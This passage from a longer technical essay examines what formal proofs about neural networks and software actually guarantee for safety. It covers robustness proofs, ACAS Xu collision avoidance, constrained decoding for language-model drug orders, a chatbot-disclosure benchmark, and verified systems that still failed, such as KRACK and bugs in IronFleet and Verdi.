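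Many changes on a road fall outside a region that lets each pixel move by only one step. If the light dims by 10 per cent, a white pixel moves by about 25 steps. A pedestrian who turns sideways or opens an umbrella also changes the image by far more than the region allows. The distance in the formula doesn't match what people see either. Bloomfield and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that are all equally far from an original, though some look almost identical to it and others look obviously different.

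The last premise covers everything after the classification, such as the software that tracks a pedestrian from one frame to the next, the decision to brake, the brakes, and the car's speed. It also covers some of what happens before. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) describes a gap between the program engineers specify and the one they prove something about. Software usually rescales a picture before passing it to the network, and the file a verifier reads may not include this step. Most tools also reason about exact real numbers, while the computer in the car rounds them.

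### Whether any safety claim needs robustness

In their 2020 notes on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues asked which claim in a safety case a proof of local robustness (they call it pointwise robustness) could support. Their answer was "we fail to see the claim".

They argue that nobody can list in advance all the points near which a classifier should give a constant answer, and that the size of the neighbourhood around each point is arbitrary. The property also assumes an odd attacker, who receives a picture and may alter it only in ways that people can't detect. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. They conclude that vision systems may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, and that research on pointwise robustness shouldn't be a priority for such systems.

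This goes a little too far. A proof of local robustness does support the narrow claim that camera noise below a stated level would not have changed the answer on a particular picture, though a hazard analysis would seldom need that claim. The argument about attackers also leaves out accidental changes. But Bloomfield and colleagues are right that the proof doesn't support a claim about people on the road without the premises above, and most of the argument for such a claim depends on those premises.

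Defenders of robustness can reply that it is necessary for safety even if it isn't sufficient. If a network stops recognising a clearly visible pedestrian when a few pixels change by an invisible amount, something is wrong with it, and engineers would want to know. This is a good reason to run the verifier, mainly because a counterexample on a clear photograph is direct evidence against the network. A proof removes only one reason for doubt, and a failed proof may not be evidence of anything, as with the toy network at ε = 0.2.

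Even the claim that local robustness is necessary for safety needs some care. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that local robustness always fails at inputs close enough to a decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches. Even a good classifier has such boundaries, because its answer has to switch somewhere between a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road.

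Their paper is mainly about a second reply, which is to prove robustness for all inputs at once instead of around chosen ones. This is global robustness: for every pair *x* and *x*′ within ε of each other, the class is the same. Stated like that, no useful classifier has it. Draw a straight line from an input of one class to an input of another. Somewhere along the line the answer changes, and two points just either side of the change are as close together as anyone likes. Athavale and colleagues therefore require the answer to stay the same only when the network's confidence, meaning the highest probability that it assigns to any class, exceeds a threshold κ:

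∀*x*, *x*′: ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε and conf(*f*(*x*)) > κ ⟹ class(*f*(*x*′)) = class(*f*(*x*)).

The network may switch its answer only where its confidence is low. The property no longer depends on a list of photographs, which removes the problem of coverage. But a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues could prove a version of global robustness only for small networks, and Athavale and colleagues tested their version on four. The toy network would still satisfy the property, and so can a classifier that is confidently and consistently wrong.

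A third reply is to prove robustness to changes that really happen on roads, such as dimming and brightening. The software can model these by adding a single number *b* to every value in the photograph *x*. Engineers can build this step into the front of the network, so that the verifier has one number to vary instead of 3,072. If *b* runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the proof covers changes of up to about 25 steps in every pixel, as long as all the pixels change by the same amount. A proof like this supports a claim that a hazard analysis might well contain, for instance that the car still recognises this pedestrian as the light fades. Alberti and colleagues list robustness to such "semantic transformations" among the higher-level properties that researchers have proposed. But the method needs a formula for each change, and there is no simple formula for rain on a windscreen. The allowed changes can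 also be very small, as in the contest benchmark whose camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

The case for local robustness is strongest in aviation, because networks there often have few inputs and each has a physical meaning. An ACAS Xu network receives a distance, two angles and two speeds, so a radius can represent sensor error. Five inputs are also few enough to cover the whole input space. If each runs from 0 to 1, then 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes with sides of 0.1 fill it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 125 regions of inputs in which an ACAS Xu network provably never changes its advice, and 52 more in which it never changes to one particular wrong answer. The paper proposes using these results as contracts that a separate verification of the whole system could assume. This is a fair answer to Bloomfield and colleagues,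 since it gives the local proofs a definite place in a larger argument, although constant advice is useful only if it is correct.

### Properties about one piece of advice

For ACAS Xu, engineers can say what the right advice is, at least in some situations. Its designers first built it as a table that scored each advisory in each situation. The table took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained the networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. Bloomfield and colleagues exempt this work from their criticism because a well-specified system existed before anyone trained a network.

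Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, each of which a pilot could understand. For example, if an intruder (the other aircraft) is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Even failed attempts to prove the properties were informative. One property held for only one of the 36 networks on which they tested it, but they later decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong. A violation of another property revealed an input where the network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain the network.

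Such a property is still only indirectly related to the hazard, a collision between two aircraft. For example, Katz and colleagues proved, for all 42 networks on which they tested the property, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In the formal version, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. They are therefore closing at over 1,900 feet per second and will meet in less than one second. The strongest turn the system can advise, 3 degrees per second, would shift the aircraft sideways by a little over 20 feet in that time. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, so if the two aircraft are at the same altitude, they will have one whatever the network advises.

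The property is a reasonable check against absurd advice, but it covers only situations in which the advice no longer matters. The other properties cover wider ranges, and some concern situations in which a turn would help. But every property constrains only a single output, and a collision results from a sequence of outputs. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the advice avoids collisions. Three years later, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) still described such a proof as missing.

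### Checking the aircraft and the network together

Open-loop verification checks a network by itself. Closed-loop verification also covers the machine the network controls, so each output affects the next input.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks whether the ACAS Xu networks can lead aircraft into a near mid-air collision. It assumes, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The method works backwards from the collision. Bak and Tran divided all the possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, their program works out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and whether the network would have given the advice that led from there to the collision. It repeats this second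 by second. If it gets back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounds the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network.

The method usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the paths without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

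Their result doesn't contradict the proofs of Katz and colleagues, since a network can satisfy all the single-output properties and still lead an aircraft into a collision. Random testing would have been a poor way to find such collisions. Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number the designers had used in an earlier evaluation, and repeated this a hundred times. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, there were about 17 near-collisions per batch, mostly between a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches would have had none.

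Safety could be proved only for the version with rounding, and only for restricted speeds. One proof fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. Another allowed the intruder any speed in the system's range, but required the aircraft to fly at 1,000 feet per second or more, in a range that starts at 100. The system could still be better than nothing despite the near-collisions, because it could cause a few that would not otherwise have happened and still reduce the total. Its designers had judged it by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. The networks were also early prototypes.

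A closed-loop property can be badly chosen too. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers. In one benchmark, VerticalCAS, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruding aircraft and is descending, 25 seconds before the two meet horizontally. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. When the pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration, the tools prove this for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5.

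Under the benchmark's own equations, no network could have prevented the violations. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is about 99.5 feet above it after two seconds even with the hardest permitted climb. The violations are also not near-collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting. The benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but a safety case that cited its results would need as many linking premises as one that cited robustness.

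Closed-loop verification is also limited to small systems. The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Most of the requirements cover a few seconds, but a car's cruise control has to be safe for the whole journey.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) avoid the time limit by analyzing the physical system before the network. They start with a control envelope (a rule for which actions are permitted in each situation) and a proof that any controller that obeys it is safe forever. They then use the rule to derive a property of the network alone, which a verifier can check.

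A simplified cruise control example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. A car is closing on the one in front at *v* = 10 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce that by *B* = 5 metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/(2*B*) = 10 metres to stop closing. Once a second, the controller may choose any acceleration that leaves the gap, one second later, larger than the distance the car would then need. Otherwise it must brake fully. With a gap of 50 metres, it may speed up by 2 metres per second, because after one second the gap is 39 metres and the car needs 14.4. With a gap of 20 metres, the same choice would leave only 9 metres, so the rule forbids it. Full braking leaves 12.5 metres, and the car then needs only 2.5.

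Full braking always preserves the condition, by the same kind of induction as in the lift example, so a car that starts with enough room never hits the one in front. The verifier must check that for every gap and speed that satisfy the condition, the network chooses a permitted acceleration. Like the properties of Katz and colleagues, this property has the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set" and concerns one output at a time. But here a theorem connects the property to the collision, replacing a linking premise that would otherwise rest on judgement. The theorem still assumes that the brakes work and that the car in front behaves as the model says.

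The formula contains *v*², and most verifiers accept only linear inequalities, so Teuber and colleagues also had to build a tool that handles such terms. They applied the method to cruise control, steering and the vertical collision-avoidance networks. For the collision-avoidance networks, they proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios. In the others, the tool listed every region where the network's advice breaks the rule. Engineers can use this list to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

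## Output format constraints as evidence of safety

The networks in those proofs are small, and each of their inputs is a number with a physical meaning. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, reads text and has billions of weights, so it is far beyond what such verifiers can handle. Engineers can still guarantee some properties of everything it writes, because ordinary software picks each word from the model's options. An output format constraint is a rule on the form of a model's output (its syntax, fields and permitted values) that this software enforces during generation.

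### How constrained decoding works

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program called a decoder picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the decoder can pick.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into drug orders. The dispensing software reads orders in JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs, so an order looks like {"dose_mg": 50}. The engineers write a schema, which is a description of the permitted outputs. It requires the field "dose_mg" and allows any whole number of milligrams from 0 to 1,000. The constraint then works as follows:

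1. Before the model starts, a program called a grammar engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings of characters are permitted.
2. At each step, the engine works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar. After {"dose_mg": 50 it allows another digit or the closing bracket. After {"dose_mg": 500 it allows only the bracket, because one more digit would take the number above 1,000.
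3. The decoder masks all the other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero. It then scales up the remaining ones so that they add up to 1.
4. The decoder picks a token, and the process repeats until the text is a complete order. At that point the engine allows the model to stop.

If the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), and *Z* is the total probability of the permitted tokens, the new probability is

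*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if the grammar permits *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the doctor wrote 50 mg. After `{"dose_mg":`, the model gives "50" a probability of 0.7, "about" 0.2 and "500" 0.1. The engine blocks "about", leaving a total probability *Z* of 0.8. Dividing by *Z* raises the probability of the right dose from 0.7 to 0.875 and that of a tenfold overdose from 0.1 to 0.125.

Masking also takes little compute. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six grammar engines, and the fastest cut the time per token by more than half on simple schemas because it filled in any text the grammar fully determined.

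### The guarantee and its conditions

Let *L*(*G*) be the set of strings that the grammar *G* permits. For every prompt, if decoding finishes, the output is guaranteed to be in *L*(*G*). The proof is another induction. After each step, the text is a prefix of some permitted string, and the engine lets the model stop only when the text is itself a permitted string.

A proof that an output format constraint keeps every dose between 0 and 1,000 mg covers every possible prompt, whereas a proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one input. But the format proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds equally for a model trained on medical records and for one with random weights, which would order random doses within that range.

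The guarantee also has conditions, the first of which is that the output is complete. Services cap the number of tokens in an answer, and a model can reach the cap in the middle of an order. In 2024, the software developer Simon Willison quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who explained that a confused model can get stuck in a loop, printing technically valid output without ever closing the object. If an order stops after `{"dose_mg": 50`, the full number may have been 500. Dispensing software should reject the order, but a program that "repairs" broken JSON by adding the missing bracket would order 50 mg.

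A second condition is that the model doesn't refuse. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its version of constrained decoding, explains that when the model refuses, the API returns the refusal in a separate field instead of an answer that fits the schema. The software using the API has to check for that field.

The third condition is that the grammar matches the schema. Engines often support only part of the schema language, and some accept a schema without enforcing all of it. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source engines on an official test suite with 45 categories, each covering one feature of the language. XGrammar let through at least one forbidden output in 38 categories. Guidance did so in only one, but it failed to compile at least one schema in 25. The hospital's safety case could therefore rely on a maximum dose that the engine doesn't enforce.

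Measured compliance therefore depends on the schema as well as the engine. OpenAI reported that its model matched the schema 100 per cent of the time in the company's own evaluation. Geng and colleagues also found full compliance on their hard set, which has schemas of 100 to 500 fields, but only for the 9 per cent that OpenAI's engine accepted. Guidance accepted 60 per cent and produced valid output for 69 per cent of those, using a small model and a time limit that caused some of the failures. Without masking, the same model produced valid output for 13 per cent. On simple function-calling schemas, which resemble the dosing schema more closely, the model produced valid output for 90 per cent without masking, and Guidance did so for 98 per cent of those it accepted.

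These figures are from January 2025, and the engines change quickly. A team can protect itself by running every finished output through an ordinary validator. *Structured outputs*, documentation from the vendor SubQ, recommends this, along with checks for refusals and cut-off text.

### Valid outputs with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from a text and return them as JSON. When the schema was only described in the prompt, the median model followed it 97.5 per cent of the time on written passages. The best model got 83 per cent of the individual values right. On meeting transcripts the best score was 23.7 per cent, although most models still followed the schema at least 80 per cent of the time. In one case a transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, and a model returned "25 to 35".

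The scoring gave no credit for "United States" where the answer was "American", so some of these errors would be harmless. The company that built the benchmark also seems to have entered its own model. But the gap between form and content appeared for every model, and enforcing the schema hardly affected it. When Singh and colleagues turned on enforcement for three models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

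Researchers disagree about whether masking itself makes answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of masking separately from the effect of instructing a model to use a format. Across six models with publicly available weights, the instruction lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average and masking lowered it by 1.6. Most recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

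Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking cannot lower the chance of the right answer, as long as the grammar permits that answer and the prompt, the expected format and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same. The proof follows from the formula for *p*′, which divides the probability of each step toward the right answer by a *Z* that is never more than 1. In the dosing example, this raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.875.

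If the doctor writes 2.5 mg, the dosing schema forbids the right answer because it allows only whole numbers. After writing "2", the model gives most of the probability to a decimal point, which the engine blocks. The model can then write the closing bracket, which gives a dose of 2 mg, or the digit 5, which gives a dose of 25 mg. Geng and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a model tries to write 89,000, cannot write the comma, and produces 890000.

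The most worrying measurements come from small models, the kind that run on a phone or a cheap server. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion weights write 200 calendar entries. Every entry was valid both when only the prompt asked for JSON and when the schema was enforced, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5 to 48 per cent. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries with the schema enforced, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. For instance, a request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180 minutes.

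Masking that enforced exactly this schema could hardly have caused such a loss, because the entries written without masking already satisfied the schema and there was almost nothing to block. The engine may have forbidden some harmless layout that the schema allows, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way. In either case, a team that monitored only validity would have seen 100 per cent before and after masking was introduced. Ray's tests used simple artificial tasks, and one of his small models gave better answers with the schema enforced, so the size of the effect won't carry over to larger systems.

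### More wrong doses at 100 per cent compliance

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues is about the chance of a right answer, but safety also depends on what happens to the wrong ones. In the hospital example, still with invented numbers, the assistant writes 10,000 orders without the constraint: 9,700 are right, 200 are valid but contain a wrong dose, and 100 are malformed. The dispensing software can't read the malformed ones, so they go to a pharmacist, who looks up the notes and enters the correct doses.

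The engineers then turn on constrained decoding, so no orders are malformed any more, and the 100 that used to reach the pharmacist go straight to dispensing. If the model gets half of those 100 wrong, 250 wrong doses reach dispensing instead of 200.

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that follow the schema | 9,900 (99%) | 10,000 (100%) |
| Right doses from the model | 9,700 | 9,750 |
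| Orders that go to a pharmacist | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong doses that pass | 200 | 250 |

Compliance has risen from 99 to 100 per cent and the model's accuracy from 97 to 97.5 per cent, as expected from the proof, but the number of wrong doses reaching patients has risen by a quarter.

The example assumes that pharmacists make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they get a fraction *e* of these 100 orders wrong, and that the constrained model gets a fraction *q* wrong. The total number of wrong doses is then 200 + 100*e* without the constraint and 200 + 100*q* with it, so the constraint increases the total whenever *q* is larger than *e*. The model got about 2 per cent of its other valid orders wrong, but *q* could well be higher, because a model may be more likely to break the format when a note is confusing. The note might not even contain a dose, and the model would still have to supply one because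 the schema requires a number.

Ray's main test shows the same shift in real data, although the models could barely do the tasks. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs by 38.5 percentage points, from 61.5 to 100 per cent. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose slightly more, by 39.4 points, from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent.

The hospital can avoid much of this by changing the schema. If the schema also allows the value "refer to pharmacist", the model can pass a confusing note to a person, although it may not always do so. SubQ's documentation suggests telling the model what to write when information is missing, such as 0 for an amount of money. In a drug order, a 0 would be dangerous because a nurse could read it as an instruction to give nothing. The hospital could also let the model work out the dose in ordinary prose first and then convert only the result to JSON.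 Lee and colleagues found that separating the two stages recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Permitted lists and hard caps

A constraint lowers risk when the values it rules out are the dangerous ones. The range from 0 to 1,000 mg was based on what the engineers thought plausible. Suppose instead that a drug's largest safe single dose is 40 mg and the schema allows only 0 to 40. The property "no completed order exceeds 40 mg" is then almost the same as a safety requirement a pharmacist would write, and it holds whatever the model does. Inferring safety from it still requires a few premises that hospital staff can check, such as that the software looked up the limit for the right drug and the right patient, since a child's limit may be lower.

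Permitted lists work similarly. If the schema lists the drugs the hospital stocks, the model can't order one that doesn't exist. But it can still confuse hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of such rules on accuracy, although in harmless tasks. In one, a model had to join the last letters of four names and could answer only with exactly four letters. Rules of this kind improved results more consistently than rules about syntax, with gains of up to 17.4 per cent. They rely on knowing in advance where the right answer must lie, and a dose limit is useful for the same reason.

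A separate check can be a better way to enforce a cap than masking. Suppose the model is about to write 400 mg for the drug with a limit of 40 mg. The engine blocks the second zero, and the order goes out as 40 mg. The 400 may have been a sign that the model had picked the wrong drug, and the mask has removed it. A check that rejects any order above 40 mg and sends it to a pharmacist enforces the same limit without hiding the original number. If 30 of the 250 wrong doses were above the limit, both methods would prevent all 30 overdoses, but pharmacists would find out about them only with the check.

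### Rules on tool calls

Many language models can also act by calling tools. The model writes a program's name and inputs, and other software runs the program. OpenAI's constrained decoding can make each call match the tool's definition, and the surrounding software can refuse calls to tools that aren't on a permitted list.

A rule that limits an assistant to a fixed list of tools can bear closely on a hazard. If a hospital's assistant has a tool for reading records and none for deleting them, it can't delete a record unless another tool gives it a way to do so. Adding a general tool for running commands on the hospital's computers would make the list almost meaningless.

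Format rules leave several things unchecked, including whether the inputs are right and what a series of calls adds up to. In Ray's calendar test, every call went to the correct tool with inputs of the correct type, but that doesn't show that the values were right. If each order may contain up to 40 mg, the assistant can place five in an hour, and the patient may receive 200 mg. Software that keeps a running total can prevent this, but only if somebody thinks to add that rule.

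Free text is the hardest part to control. Suppose the assistant may message patients. The schema can require a patient number and a message of at most 500 characters, and the list of permitted tools can include the messaging tool, but a message that tells a patient to double the dose satisfies both. A list of forbidden words wouldn't help much, because the same words appear in good advice. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), which formally verifies limits on agents' actions, explicitly excludes truthfulness and non-deception from its scope.

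### How a disclosure rule became a set of boxes

safeNLP, a benchmark in the 2025 verification contest, concerns truthfulness. Its proposers, Marco Casadio and three colleagues, start from a European rule that chatbots must disclose that they aren't human when asked. They argue that developers should guarantee this firmly and, if possible, formally. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the proposers' account of turning the rule into a problem for verifiers. The benchmark tests a small classifier, not a chatbot's replies. The classifier sorts sentences into two classes, positive and negative, and must recognise the positive ones.

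The proposers collected sentences, generated variants of each positive one, and used a language model called Sentence-BERT to convert them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. For each positive sentence, they drew the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its variants. If *B* is one of these boxes, the property is

∀*x* ∈ *B*: class(*f*(*x*)) = positive.

The table follows the requirement through each step.

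| Step | What it lost |
|---|---|
| The rule about the chatbot's answer became a task of recognising the user's question. | The answer itself. The chatbot could recognise the question and still claim to be human. |
| A dataset called R-U-A-Robot stood in for all the ways of asking. | Questions that nobody collected, and questions whose meaning depends on earlier messages. |
| Programs made variants by changing characters, words or whole sentences. | Rephrasings that the programs didn't produce. Some variants may also have changed the meaning. |
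| Sentence-BERT supplied the embeddings, and the classifier received 30 numbers for each sentence. | Any difference in meaning that the 30 numbers don't preserve. The proof takes the conversion on trust. |
| A box replaced each group of variants. | Genuine questions whose embeddings fall outside every box. |
| The verifier checks that the classifier answers "positive" everywhere in a box. | Any requirement about negative sentences. A classifier that always answers "positive" would pass. |
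| The contest used a random sample of 1,080 boxes, with 20 seconds for each. | The boxes outside the sample, and any that a tool couldn't settle in time. |

A further problem is that the boxes can include sentences with a different meaning. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that "Are you a robot?" were at (0.2, 0.7) and "r u a robot" at (0.4, 0.5). The smallest box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the other, so it also contains the point (0.35, 0.65). That point might belong to no sentence, or to "Do you like robots?" If it belongs to "Do you like robots?", a proof for the box requires the classifier to treat that sentence as a question about the chatbot's nature.

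The remaining statement is about the local robustness of a classifier with about 4,000 weights, over a box of embeddings instead of a box of pixels. The sample also includes boxes for a second classifier, trained on a dataset about harmful medical advice, and the property has the same form there. As the proposers point out, this subject is closer to a real hazard than the film reviews used in most earlier work on verifying language systems, but the theorem is of the same kind.

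The proposers sensibly suggest using such classifiers to screen messages before they reach a larger model. Whenever the classifier recognises the question, a chatbot company could have ordinary software send the stored reply "I am an AI system" in place of an answer from the language model. This would restore what the first step lost, without any proof about a language model. The company would still need to measure how often the filter misses a genuine question, which it could do by testing the filter on new questions from real users.

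## Formally verified systems that still failed

Engineers proved properties of software and microchips long before anyone tried to verify a neural network, and in some cases both the proof and the later failure are public. A failure doesn't make a correct proof wrong, so each case needs an explanation of how the system failed despite the proof.

A formally verified system can still fail for three reasons. The engineers may never have stated the property that mattered. For example, if they prove only that the lift's motor never runs with the doors open, they have not stated that the lift must sometimes move. They may have stated the property wrongly, for instance by writing *d* = 0 where they meant *d* = 1. Or the faulty part may have been outside the verification boundary, which separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the parts it assumes work correctly. The mechanic's wire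 in New York was outside the boundary because the proof assumed that the readings from the door contacts were correct.

A failure in a verified system is an example of engineers proving what they can check instead of what matters only if it involved a property they left out of the specification. They must also have left it out because something else was easier to check, and the record often doesn't show whether they did.

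### Two proofs about Wi-Fi

In October 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack on WPA2, the standard that then protected practically every secured Wi-Fi network. The attack let someone within radio range read traffic that should have been secret. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called the handshake, to agree on a fresh key. An encryption method then uses the key to scramble the data. Researchers had proved that both parts were secure, and Vanhoef (2017) pointed out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the talk presenting the attack, that for over a decade nobody had found any attack on the handshake except guessing the password.

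The encryption combines each packet with a stream of random-looking bits that depends only on the key and the packet's number. The number starts at zero when the device installs the key and goes up by one with each packet. If a number repeats under the same key, so does the stream. Suppose the stream is 0110 and the first packet is 1010. Encryption flips each bit of the packet that lines up with a 1 in the stream, so the device sends 1100. If the second packet is 0011 and the device uses the same stream again, it sends 0101. An attacker who can guess the first packet compares 1010 with 1100, recovers the stream 0110, and uses it to turn 0101 back into 0011.

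The device installs the key when it receives the third handshake message and then sends an acknowledgement. The attacker blocks the acknowledgement, so the access point sends the third message again. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets the packet number to zero.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), explains why neither proof ruled this out. A 2005 analysis of the handshake had shown that it produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays them. That theorem still holds, because the attacker never learns the key. The proofs about the encryption hold too, but they assume that packet numbers never repeat. If packet *i* uses key *kᵢ* and number *nᵢ*, the assumption is

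∀*i* ≠ *j*: *kᵢ* = *kⱼ* ⟹ *nᵢ* ≠ *nⱼ*.

Someone had to show that the handshake makes the formula true, but the formal model of the handshake left out the moment when a device installs its key. In a safety case, the formula would have been the premise linking the two proofs. Nobody had proved it, so this is a failure of an unstated property.

This failure may also be an example of the streetlight effect, depending on why nobody examined the two parts together. Green says nobody did because it is hard. The number of cases grows exponentially as pieces are added, and protocols are already near the limit of what people can reason about. A commenter who regularly verifies code disagreed, arguing that joining the proofs would have been easy if the standards body, the IEEE, had demanded it before approval. Green also blames the IEEE. Its documents were hard for outside researchers to get, and they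 described the handshake's steps only in scattered pseudocode, not formally.

Later work partly supports both of them. By 2020, other researchers had built a formal model of WPA2 that included key installation and let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The model showed the attacks when they left out the countermeasures, and they proved that certain countermeasures are sufficient. So the missing property could be stated and checked, but the model had to cover seven interacting mechanisms, and it came 15 years after the handshake proof. Intuition had not been enough either, since Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attacks in 2018 that bypassed their own first countermeasures.

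Android 6 had a further fault. Its Wi-Fi program cleared the key from memory after first installing it, so the second installation used a key made entirely of zeros, which anyone can guess. The 2005 proof did not cover this fault because it was about the protocol, not the programs that implement it.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. The protocols that achieve this are hard to program correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs of three kinds.

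| System | Property never stated | Property stated wrongly | Fault outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 14 |

Eleven of the 14 faults outside the boundary were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Verdi, for instance, regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one. If the server crashed between the two steps, the data was lost. The proof of the protocol assumed that saved data would not be lost.

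The other three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. The package included a prover that crashed on starting because its libraries were built for a different type of processor. The script that ran the prover read only the first line of the result and missed the crash message, so it reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false. A separate bug caused the tool to report success if a user interrupted it.

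Chapar has a misstated property. One of its example programs stores a photo and then a post that says "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo, so the program contains a check meant to fail if the photo is missing. The check tests the post instead, and it runs only when the post exists, so it can never fail.

IronFleet's specification did not require servers to discard duplicate requests, which occur because networks duplicate packets and clients resend requests that appear lost. If a request adds one to a counter, a server that processes both copies adds two. IronFleet's servers did discard duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

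IronFleet's developers confirmed this but didn't consider it a bug. They said they had known about it, their definition of consistency didn't include handling each request exactly once, and the application running on top could remove duplicates. They then added a code comment saying that the specification doesn't cover exactly-once handling. Their position is reasonable for a library, as long as everyone who builds on it reads the comment. But the case isn't good evidence of the streetlight effect, since nothing suggests that the developers chose the narrower definition because the wider one was too hard to prove.

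One of Verdi's bugs could be classified in two ways. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and tried to catch up, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed the server helping it. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the memory limit belongs to the surrounding software. It could equally be counted under unstated properties, since nobody had proved anything about how much memory the function needs.

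Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made a server crash or hang. A stopped server gives no wrong answers, and the proofs for Verdi and Chapar did not guarantee that a server would answer at all. Even with a perfect shim layer, users would have had no proof that a server would respond. The study recommends proving this, because the purpose of copying data to several machines is to keep the service running when one of them fails.

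In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistake in how the verified parts of the three systems carried out their protocols. They suggest that this is because a proof adds redundancy. A verified part can break a proved property only if the code has a mistake and the specification or verifier has another that hides it, whereas one mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure.

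### The libcrux dispute

The company Cryspen (called CE Labs in later versions of the paper cited here) publishes libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries of cryptographic code for other programs to use, and has formally verified parts of libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in code without proofs and four in the specifications and proofs themselves. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, so both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute over these findings.

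Nine of the errors were in unverified code. One of them, an error in the order of bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another resembles the Wi-Fi attack. The code numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages and then repeated numbers under the same key. The Wi-Fi proofs missed the same kind of repetition, but here the counting code had no proof at all.

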